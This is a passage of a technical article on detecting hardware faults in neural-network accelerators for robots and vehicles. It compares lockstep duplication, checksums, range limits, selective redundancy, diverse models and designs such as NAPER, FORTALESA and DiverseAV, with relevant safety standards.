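A designer can store the weights once, in memory that both modules read, or give each module its own copy. If the modules share one copy, any error that gets past the error-correcting code reaches both. Separate copies confine such an error to one module, so the comparison detects it once it changes a compared output.

Safe-NEureka's code adds 7 check bits to every 32 bits of data, which takes 22% more memory, compared with 100% more for a second copy. The relative overhead is higher for shorter words. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) describes a circuit that protects each 16-bit weight separately. It corrects one flipped bit, and if it detects two, it sets the weight to zero so that a wildly wrong value can't spread through the network. The circuit adds 47.5% to the area.

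Raji and colleagues tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits with about 81,000 weights. When one bit in ten is wrong, they report accuracy more than 300% higher than with the code alone. At that rate, about a fifth of the weights would have three or more flipped bits, which the code can't handle reliably. Working memory has far fewer errors, so the result is a poor guide to the benefit in service. Zeroing also needs its own alarm if the modules share their weights, because both modules will use the zero and their outputs will still match.

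Keeping two copies of the weights doesn't protect against damage in the file they were both loaded from. The loader should calculate a checksum of the file and compare it with the value the developers recorded at release. If the checksum is first calculated after loading, later checks will compare the weights against a damaged reference. Comparing the two modules' checksums only with each other would show that they had loaded the same file, but not that the file was intact.

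Bits can also flip after loading, so software should repeat the check during operation. Reading 25 megabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes 2.5 milliseconds, which is only 0.25% of the time if done once a second but 7.5% if done for every frame. Checking once a second is too slow for the 200-millisecond fault-tolerant time interval in the braking example. The slow check is still acceptable when each module has its own copy of the weights, because the output comparison catches urgent errors and the checksum finds flips that haven't yet affected the output. If the modules share one copy, the error-correcting code has to detect flips within the 200 milliseconds.

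Deliberate attacks are more dangerous than random flips because an attacker can choose the most damaging bits. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a few flipped bits reduced accuracy by up to 90%. Altering one of two separate copies may make the outputs differ and trigger an alarm, but altering a shared copy, or both copies in the same way, goes undetected because the outputs still agree.

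A checksum that adds up the weights also fails against an attacker, who can raise one weight and lower another by the same amount. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to change the weights undetected, provided the attacker can't also replace the reference value. Reloading a module from protected memory removes altered weights but doesn't close the route the attacker used to get in.

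### NAPER's two different networks

NAPER is meant for small devices, such as outdoor surveillance cameras, that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. It protects the weights of two networks that have the same architecture but are deliberately trained from different random starts. The device averages their outputs, which tends to be more accurate than using either network alone.

For each layer, NAPER stores the sum of the two networks' corresponding weights:

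$$\delta = \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

Suppose a weight is 5 in one network and 3 in the other, and the software has stored their sum, 8. If a flipped bit turns the 5 into 69, the sum becomes 72 and no longer matches the stored one. The software calculates a checksum of that weight's layer in each network and compares it with a stored value to find out which network is damaged. It can then restore the damaged weight as 8 − 3 = 5. If both checksums are correct, the stored sum itself is damaged, and the software recalculates it. While one network is being repaired, the other keeps producing answers. The repair runs in the time left between inputs.

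Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, with image-classification networks. NAPER was about 40% faster than TMR, both with and without injected bit flips, partly because it finds an error with one comparison instead of two. At the tightest deadline, its accuracy was on average 4.2 percentage points higher. One network correctly classified 64.3% of images from 100 classes with NAPER, against 57.1% with TMR. Like TMR, NAPER needs about three times the memory of an unprotected network, because it stores two networks and their sums.

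The rule compares stored weights, not answers, so the networks can disagree about an image without causing an alarm. But it covers only weights in memory. A broken multiplier leaves the weights intact and the sum correct, so the wrong output goes into the average unnoticed. NAPER also can't restore a layer that is damaged in both networks. With floating-point weights, subtracting one weight from the rounded sum may not return every bit of the other. Storing the bitwise exclusive-or of the weights instead would make the recovery exact.

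### Independently written programs

Building different versions to avoid shared mistakes is an old idea in software, known as *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then all of them ran on the same million test cases.

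Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independent failures would have produced. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

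The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, and students wrote them all for a single problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability calculations must allow for shared failures, but they didn't claim that writing different versions is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, varying the agent, the language model and the programming language. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

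Redundancy still greatly reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures.

The two studies disagree about what caused the shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Their agents received Knight and Leveson's specification word for word, but Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity had caused any of the shared failures in their own study. In either case, using different programmers does not remove a difficulty that all of them face.

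### How often different networks make the same mistake

Neural networks learn their task from examples instead of a written specification, so networks trained on similar data can have the same gaps. Some images are also hard for any network.

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* measured the overlap in errors among three traffic-sign classification networks of different design. The networks misclassified 4%, 7% and 8% of the test images. On average across pairs, the more accurate network also made 44% of the less accurate network's errors. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 5%.

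Using more varied architectures doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. The average overlap between two architectures' errors was 0.47, and it rose to 0.54 among the four most accurate. In one test, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of them from two classes.

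Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability of a joint error is

$$P = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Applied to two person detectors that each miss 1% of people, it gives:

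| Correlation between misses | Both detectors miss the person |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% |
| 0.26 | 0.27% |
| 0.36 | 0.37% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 1% |

The earlier comparison of voting rules assumed that the detectors' misses were independent, and gave 1oo2 a miss rate of 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.36, the rate would be about 0.37%, which is 37 times as high but still well below the 1% of a single detector or an identical pair.

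The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, in which pairs of language models judged whether statements were true, as measured from the models' internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet using different families reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates were high enough that accuracy mattered about as much as correlation. For detectors that miss only 1%, correlation accounts for nearly all joint misses, so the same drop in correlation would prevent about a quarter of them.

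Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of 17 vision-language models were so correlated that the models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Choosing only the best models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall.

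### Different models or an exact comparison

A second model can catch some of the first model's mistakes, but only because the two sometimes disagree when both modules are healthy. The more they disagree, the harder it is to spot a hardware fault. Nagao and Machida's measurements show the conflict clearly. The percentages include objects that a detector reported but that did not exist:

| Detectors | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
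|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family | 76.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| FCOS and SSD, with different designs | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |

The more varied pair has half as many joint errors but almost three times as many disagreements. If a frame contains four objects and the disagreements are independent, the similar pair disagrees about at least one object in 30% of frames and the varied pair in 69%, so a robot can't stop at every disagreement.

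Suppose each frame contains four objects, the modules process 30 frames a second, and a permanent defect makes one module miss an additional 1% of objects. In an identical pair, the first mismatch would typically appear within about a second. In the varied pair, the disagreement rate would rise from about 25% to 26%. Detecting that change reliably would take around 15,000 objects, or two minutes of driving, even if every object were independent. In practice it would take much longer, because successive frames show the same objects and the normal disagreement rate changes with the scene.

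The argument for using different models is that model mistakes are far more common than hardware faults. Even a perfect comparison of identical copies would prevent very few of the system's wrong answers, whereas a different second model could reveal many of the first model's mistakes. *The Safety Shell* (2023) argues that an unsupervised automated vehicle needs at least two different driving channels for this purpose.

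The advantage of identical copies is that, when their outputs should be bit-identical, any mismatch indicates a fault, even one still too small to change a label. When different models disagree, either or both may be wrong. *The Safety Shell* itself describes different channels as necessary but not sufficient for detecting such mistakes, and warns that too strict a comparison limits the situations in which the vehicle can operate.

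The traffic-sign study tested systems that could decline to answer. In its simulation, faults and attacks gradually compromised the networks, and the system regularly restarted them. Two networks that had to agree avoided wrong answers 96.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for three networks with a majority vote. When all the networks were healthy, three did better than two. These figures count a declined answer as a success, which is reasonable for a robot that can stop but not for a car that must keep steering.

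A partial compromise is to vary the inputs instead of the models. Jha, Cui and colleagues ran two copies of the same driving software on one computer and gave them alternate camera frames (*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, 2022). Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene but differ in many bits, so a permanent fault tends to affect the copies differently. A checker compared their steering, throttle and brake commands and tolerated small differences.

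In simulated drives with GPU faults, the checker caught 87% of the faults that caused an accident or moved the car at least two metres off its path, and 87% of its alarms were for such faults. Full duplication with a similarly loose comparison caught 84% of them, but only 18% of its alarms were for such faults. Only 37 of about 3,000 runs had these consequences, so the small difference in detection is not meaningful, but the difference in unnecessary alarms is large. Both copies still used the same network, and Jha and colleagues excluded sensor faults and the network's own mistakes.

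If the budget allows, the best solution is to use a separate comparison for each problem. Two identical modules run the main network, and a checker requires their outputs to match exactly, which detects hardware faults. A smaller, different model, preferably using a different type of sensor, checks whether the agreed answer is plausible. A mismatch between the identical modules should trigger the fault response, such as a retry or a reset. If the answer fails the plausibility check, resetting the hardware won't help, so the robot should slow down or collect more evidence.

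A designer with only two modules has to choose when to run the same model on both and when to run different ones. One option is to run the same model on every hundredth frame and different models on the rest. At 30 frames a second, this checks for permanent faults every 3.3 seconds but misses almost all transient faults. It suits a slow robot better than a car.

### Which standards cover shared errors

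ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including those caused by design mistakes. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes the usual approach, in which engineers remove systematic faults, such as design defects, during development and protect against transient faults during operation. Compiler bugs are systematic faults, and ISO 26262 requires developers to justify their confidence in software tools whose errors could affect safety. The single-point and latent fault metrics cover only random hardware faults, so a lockstep pair can score 99.9% on them even if the network it runs is badly trained.

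ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on *safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in an unfamiliar scene. Developers who follow the standard identify conditions that trigger such mistakes, reduce the risk, and keep looking for unknown conditions after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, covering training data and how to argue that a network is safe enough. Adversarial inputs and deliberate bit flips also come under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the vehicle cybersecurity standard. For industrial machines, IEC 61508 also covers design mistakes. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

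## Deciding whether a cheaper method will do

Lockstep repeats every calculation, although most faults do no harm and some harmful ones produce obvious errors, such as an activation a trillion times too large. Before duplicating the full computation, a designer should ask which faults the system has to catch and whether a smaller check would catch them. The accelerator in the earlier FIT example has to detect 97.1% of its harmful faults. A smaller check has to reach that figure across the whole accelerator, counting faults in circuits it doesn't cover.

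### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and there is a way to calculate the column sums of a product without calculating the product itself. Comparing these sums with those of the actual product reveals many errors. Engineers call this *algorithm-based fault tolerance*, and it dates from 1984. Take

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad
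B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad
AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}
$$

1. Add up the columns of *A*, which gives [4, 6].
2. Multiply these sums by *B*, which gives [4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72].
3. Add up the columns of the product, which gives [19 + 43, 22 + 50] = [62, 72].
4. Compare the two results. Here they match.

If a fault flips the bit worth 8 in the last entry, 50 becomes 58. The column sums of the product are then [62, 80], so the second column is 8 too high. For the rows, multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*, [11, 15], gives [41, 93], but the row sums of the damaged product are [41, 101]. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and software can subtract 8 to correct it without repeating the multiplication.

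The check can also detect corrupted weights in memory, but only if the row sums of *B* date from before the corruption. Suppose memory holds 72 instead of the 8 in *B*. If the software calculates the sums afterwards, both sides of the comparison use the wrong weight and agree. If the developers stored the row sums [11, 15] when they released the network, the expected sums are still [41, 93], but the rows of the product add up to 169 and 349, so the check detects the error.

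Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-add operations. The column check takes about 3*n*²: *n*² to add up the columns of *A*, *n*² to multiply the sums by *B*, and *n*² to add up the columns of the product. The check therefore takes about 3/*n* as much work as the multiplication, which is 3% for *n* = 100 and 0.3% for *n* = 1,000. In the 2×2 example, the check takes more work than the multiplication.

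The column check is also a poor choice when *A* has only one row, as when a language model generates one token at a time. The column sums of a single row are the row itself, so the check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check with stored sums still takes little arithmetic, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that checksums need additional memory accesses, and memory speed already limits most language-model inference.

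Unlike repeating the same multiplication on the same hardware, a checksum can also catch permanent faults. The checksum calculation uses different numbers, so a stuck output bit is unlikely to cause matching errors in the product and the checksum.

### Rounding and what the checksum leaves out

In integer arithmetic, the two sets of sums agree exactly, so any mismatch indicates a fault. The check has to use the full 32-bit sums, because the equality no longer holds after the accelerator rounds and clips them to 8 bits. An accelerator that delivers only 8-bit results therefore needs the check built in. *TR-ABFT*, by Hua, Bai and colleagues, proposes such a check for 8-bit-style quantised inference on satellites. Software schedules a checksum for each tile and runs the checks on the accelerator's existing array, so it needs no second array.

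Floating-point checksums need a tolerance, because rounding makes the two sets of sums differ even on healthy hardware. The classical tolerance is *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative error of one rounding. The theory behind it requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

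*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) therefore measured the normal differences instead of deriving a limit. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096×4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and used them to estimate a tolerance that rounding should exceed in only one multiplication in a million. Khosla then flipped single bits in finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, or 76%, below the 90% target set beforehand. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 flips in the lowest digit bits.

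The missed digit flips are probably harmless, since they changed a value by at most about 3%. The missed exponent flips are a bigger concern because some may shrink a large activation to almost nothing. Such a flip changes the row sum by no more than the activation's original size, which can easily fall within the tolerance for a row of 4,096 values.

How the software adds up the results matters too. An earlier version of Khosla's check reduced the whole product to a single sum and missed all 1,800 sign and digit flips. Comparing each row separately revealed most of the sign flips.

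One false alarm per million matrix multiplications may still be too many. A network with 50 matrix multiplications, running at 30 frames a second, performs 1,500 a second and would have a false alarm about every 11 minutes. Repeating the multiplication doesn't clear such an alarm if the GPU produces identical bits each time, as the T4 did in Khosla's tests. If the repeat gives a different result, the fault was probably transient, but the same result could come from rounding or a permanent fault, and the system has to repeat the multiplication on other hardware to find out which.

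Results from defective hardware are even less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines withdrawn for silent data corruption and also tested checksums. According to Khosla, they used 32-bit arithmetic, where the classical tolerance is valid, and the checksums still missed the corruption on 14 of 15 machines. Ma and colleagues attributed this to errors small enough to pass as rounding. Such errors can accumulate during training but may not change the answer of a single inference, so checksums could miss a much smaller share of harmful errors in inference.

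GPU software is another obstacle. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most large matrix multiplications in training run in vendors' closed libraries, which outside developers can't modify to add a checksum. A check added afterwards sees only the stored bfloat16 output, whose rounding hides many errors. A custom kernel can check the sums before storing them, but the developer then has to maintain it and keep it fast.

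Checksums also don't cover activation functions, pooling, normalisation or the code that turns scores into boxes. They don't help if the controller fetches the wrong picture either, because both sides of the comparison then use it. Tedeschi and colleagues report that matrix multiplication took about 67% of the processing time in an object detector that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues studied in 2017. If harmful faults were spread evenly over the processing time, a perfect checksum would catch only about 67% of them. Running the remaining third twice would cover the rest and increase the total time by about a third instead of doubling it.

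### Limiting the range of activations

Many of the worst errors in floating-point networks produce huge numbers, as when the flipped exponent bit turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷. *Range limits* catch these with very little extra computation. Engineers run the network on a large set of normal inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. In service, the software replaces any value outside its layer's range.

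Suppose a layer's activations never exceed 12 in these test runs. If a fault turns an activation of 3 into a billion, the software replaces it with 12. The value is still wrong by 9, but the following layers can often tolerate an error of that size. Ranger, the method from the earlier range-restriction study, limits selected layers this way. A similar method, FT-ClipAct, uses activation functions with a built-in upper limit.

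Range limits don't catch errors that stay within the range. If a fault turns an activation of 11 into 0, a pedestrian may disappear from the output although every value looks normal. The problem is worse with 8-bit integers, because designers usually choose the scale so that normal activations fill most of the available range. A flipped top bit then often produces another plausible number. Tedeschi and colleagues consider HAp-FT, which compares similar filters and tolerates small differences, likewise less effective for integers than for floating-point numbers.

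The limits can also clip correct values, for example when low sun produces brighter images than any in the test set. And because clipping hides errors, a permanent fault may go unrepaired for months. The software should count how often it clips in each layer and report a sudden increase, so that the limits also serve as a rough detector.

### Duplicating only the vulnerable parts

Selective duplication repeats only the layers or circuits whose faults are most likely to cause harm. Its benefit depends on how unevenly the harm is distributed. The following example uses assumed numbers and a perfect comparison:

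| Part of the network that runs twice | Extra time | Harmful faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable fifth | 20% | 60% |
| Most vulnerable half | 50% | 88% |
| Most vulnerable four-fifths | 80% | 98% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

Duplicating the first fifth of the network brings a large benefit for little overhead, but reaching 97.1% requires duplicating almost four-fifths of it. Selective duplication is therefore most useful when the target is modest or when a small part of the design causes nearly all the harm.

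Ranking the layers requires a large fault-injection campaign for each network. For systolic arrays, these campaigns now take less computing time. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates the array's circuits only while injecting a fault and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software. On average, this was 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip in RTL and 6% slower than software-level injection. It covers transient faults in the array, so the controller and permanent faults still need separate tests.

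*FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) presents a 48×48 systolic array that can change its level of protection from layer to layer. Each layer can run without redundancy, on pairs of processing elements, or on groups that take a majority vote. Pairs halve the number of different results the array can calculate at once. Voting reduces it to a third or a quarter, depending on whether the design uses groups of three or four.

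The paired mode is meant to correct errors without repeating the calculation. In one version, the main element replaces its running sum with the average of its own and its partner's at every step. If a fault makes the main element's sum 64 too high, the error shrinks to 32, then 16, then 8, and soon almost vanishes. But if the same fault strikes the partner, the main element's error grows from 32 to 48 to 56 and approaches 64. Averaging therefore corrects faults in only one of the two elements, which fits the finding that the paired mode nearly halved the vulnerability of some layers.

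The other version zeroes every bit where the two sums differ. If the correct sum is 20 and a flipped bit turns one copy into 84, the result is still 20. If the flip turns one copy into 4, the result is 4, because the rule can't restore a 1 that has flipped to 0. A designer who needs dependable detection should use the mismatch to trigger an alarm or a retry instead of relying on either correction.

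The four versions of FORTALESA use 12% to 23% more area and 11% to 22% more power than an ordinary array. Their maximum clock speed is 7% to 25% lower, which slows even the unprotected layers. Triplicating only the vulnerable layers can make a network up to three times as fast as triplicating all of them.

Cherezova and colleagues also report that FORTALESA needs one-sixth of the resources of fixed triplication. Their measure multiplies area by power, so it counts the saving twice. Triplicating the whole array would roughly triple both, making the product about nine times that of an ordinary array, compared with about 1.3 to 1.5 times for FORTALESA. By area alone, fixed triplication needs closer to 2.5 times as much as FORTALESA. A smaller array with fixed triplication, matched to FORTALESA's speed in voting mode, scored better than FORTALESA on the same measure. As with Safe-NEureka, switching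 between modes is worthwhile only if much of the work doesn't need protection.

The reliability results are limited because Cherezova and colleagues calculated how each fault would change a layer's output instead of simulating the circuit, and they assumed that the majority vote corrects every fault. The design protects the registers and multipliers in the array but not the controller or the memory.

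Aphelios, Sun and colleagues' 2025 accelerator, starts by protecting the control logic instead. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, it duplicates the control and data-loading circuits and adds a small second array to recompute only the most significant outputs, which a sorting circuit picks while the network runs. These additions increase area by 30.6%, energy use by 33% and running time by 11%. The overheads are nearly the same for an image classifier and an object detector.

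These overheads are low for a design that covers the controller, whose faults often corrupt results silently. But if the sorting circuit ranks the outputs after the main array has calculated them, a fault that turns a large output into a small one could also remove it from the list to be checked. That would be a serious gap in a person detector. Tedeschi and colleagues also point out that Aphelios cannot recover automatically after it detects a controller fault.

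Other designs detect only permanent faults. Tedeschi and colleagues describe one that tests processing elements with known calculations whenever they are idle, and sets the output of a defective element to zero. It adds less than 17% to the logic on an FPGA and takes no extra time. But a network that keeps the whole array busy leaves few idle cycles for testing, and setting an output to zero doesn't recover the correct value.

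### Protecting only the critical answer

Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, propose protecting only the calculations behind a network's critical answers. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier in which a wrong "stop" is dangerous but a wrong "no parking" is not.

Part of the first layer runs redundantly and finds the edges in the image. The ordinary network uses this output to classify the sign, while a simple, protected program uses it to measure the distance from the sign's centre to its edge in every direction. For an octagon, plotting distance against direction gives a curve with eight peaks. The system accepts "stop" only if the program confirms the octagon, and other signs don't need confirmation.

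In the protected part, the software performs each operation twice and compares the results. If they differ, it repeats only that operation, so it recovers almost immediately. This method can miss permanent faults, like any repetition on the same hardware.

This is an early proposal, and Doran and Veljanovska describe their results as preliminary. They replaced one of the 96 filters in the first layer with a standard edge filter and found that the network's confidence in "stop" depended heavily on which filter they replaced. They also cite an earlier study, which concluded that partial redundancy can't guarantee reliable execution and that its benefit depends on the network.

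The shape test works because every stop sign is an octagon. A person can stand, crouch or be hidden behind a pallet, so no equally simple shape test exists for the robot's detector. Running the shape test only when the network reports a stop sign also won't catch a fault that makes the network miss one. To catch that, the system would also have to flag a mismatch when there is an octagon but the network doesn't report a stop sign.

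### Sharing one computer between two agents

DiverseAV, the alternate-frame method of Jha and colleagues, runs two copies of the driving software, or *agents*, on one computer. Each agent does about half the work, so GPU use rose only from 14% to 15% in their tests, although memory use doubled. Full duplication also needs twice the memory, plus a second set of processors.

The checker learns from long fault-free drives how much healthy agents' commands normally differ, and it sets separate limits for different speeds and accelerations. In service, it averages the difference over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the limit for the car's current speed and acceleration. Without averaging, it would raise false alarms whenever one agent began to brake a frame before the other.

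Jha and colleagues also tested how well a single agent could reveal GPU faults. In the table, *recall* is the share of hazardous faults that raised an alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that came from hazardous faults.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Single agent compared with its own previous commands | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Full duplication with a tolerant comparison of commands | 0.18 | 0.84 |

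The single agent did badly because normal driving includes sudden changes and the car's controller smooths out many errors. A second agent gives a reference for what the command should be.

DiverseAV compares less favourably with full duplication than the table suggests. The duplicated system missed some hazards only because its checker tolerated some difference between the two outputs. Jha and colleagues expect that a tightly coupled pair would have caught them all, though they consider one too expensive for a driving computer.

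Low precision also matters less in service than in a test that injects a fault into every run. At the 500 FIT assumed earlier, a million cars each driving an hour a day would average one fault every two days, or one a day if each carried twice the hardware. Even if every fault raised an alarm, the fleet would average only one stop a day. None of the three methods' precision figures is much of a guide to false alarms on healthy hardware, but neither DiverseAV nor the duplicated system raised any in the fault-free runs.

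Recall is the greater concern. A permanent fault in the shared GPU that made both agents brake too weakly by a similar amount would go unnoticed. Jha and colleagues put the chance of a missed hazard at 4 in 3,189 runs, but most of those runs were harmless. About one in eight hazardous faults went undetected. Because there were only 37 hazardous runs, the true recall could be anywhere from about 72% to 94%, which is below the 97.1% in the FIT example.

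### Cheaper methods and full duplication compared

| Method | Faults covered | Extra area | Extra time | Extra energy | Recovery | Depends on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second accelerator | Nearly all that change one copy's result | About 100% | Almost none | About 100% | Retry or stop | No |
| Safe-NEureka's split array | Most faults in the accelerator | 15% | 70–90% | 88–123% | Repeats a tile | No |
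| Checksums | Wrong matrix products | None if done in software | Under 3% for large matrices, plus memory access | Little for large matrices | Corrects one entry or repeats the product | Layer sizes and number format |
| Range limits | Extreme values | Little | Little | Little | Replaces the value with an estimate | Yes |
| FORTALESA | Registers and multipliers in the array | 12–23% | Two to four times as long for protected layers, plus a slower clock | Depends on the modes chosen | Corrects in place, sometimes wrongly in paired mode | Yes |
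| Aphelios | Control, data loading and the largest outputs | 31% | 11% | 33% | Not automatic for the controller | Partly |
| DiverseAV | Faults that clearly change the driving | No second processor, but twice the memory | Almost none | Little | Hands over to a backup system | Yes |

These figures come from different chips and networks, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the lower-overhead methods get most of their savings by leaving something unchecked, and faults in the unchecked part can use up the entire fault budget.

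Suppose the example accelerator's 35 FIT of harmful faults consist of 25 FIT in the multiplier array, 7 in the controller and 3 in the remaining circuits. Checksums that catch 99% of the array's faults leave 0.25 FIT, and a duplicated controller with the same coverage leaves 0.07. If nothing protects the remaining circuits, the total is 3.32 FIT, more than three times the budget of 1 FIT. To meet the budget, the designer has to catch at least 77% of the faults in those circuits. If the controller and the remaining circuits together take up a fifth of the chip, duplicating both adds about 20% to its area, far less than a second accelerator would.

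Leaving even a small part of a processor's work unchecked can put coverage below safety targets. Several designs for ordinary processors check a large, fast core by having smaller cores repeat its work in short segments. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *PEEK* that earlier designs of this kind skipped the operating system's privileged code, which took only about 5% of the computation time. With that code unchecked, coverage fell below the 97% target for ASIL C even in programs that rarely use it, and below the 90% target for ASIL B in nearly all the embedded programs they tested. Their own design also repeats the privileged code and slows the main core by only about 2%. It could protect the processor that controls an accelerator, but it doesn't check the accelerator's calculations.

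The case for using less than full duplication is strongest for integer accelerators with large layers. Checksums there are exact and add little overhead, and the designer can duplicate the small circuits that the checksums don't cover. For floating-point networks on GPUs, recent evidence favours full duplication if the system needs high coverage. Khosla's check missed about a quarter of exponent flips even under controlled conditions, and range limits can't catch flips that make a value smaller. Both methods are still useful on a GPU that would otherwise have no protection.

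Full duplication may also cause less delay than it seems. Even in redundancy mode, Safe-NEureka finishes running its person detector long before the next camera frame arrives. If the accelerator has no other work, a selective method would save energy but wouldn't let the robot react noticeably sooner.

Updates to the network also favor duplication. Range limits, FORTALESA's choice of modes and DiverseAV's thresholds come from tests of a particular network, so after retraining, engineers have to repeat those tests before they can rely on the old coverage figure. An exact comparison of two copies needs no new thresholds, so a carmaker that updates its driving network every month may save more on testing than it spends on the second accelerator.
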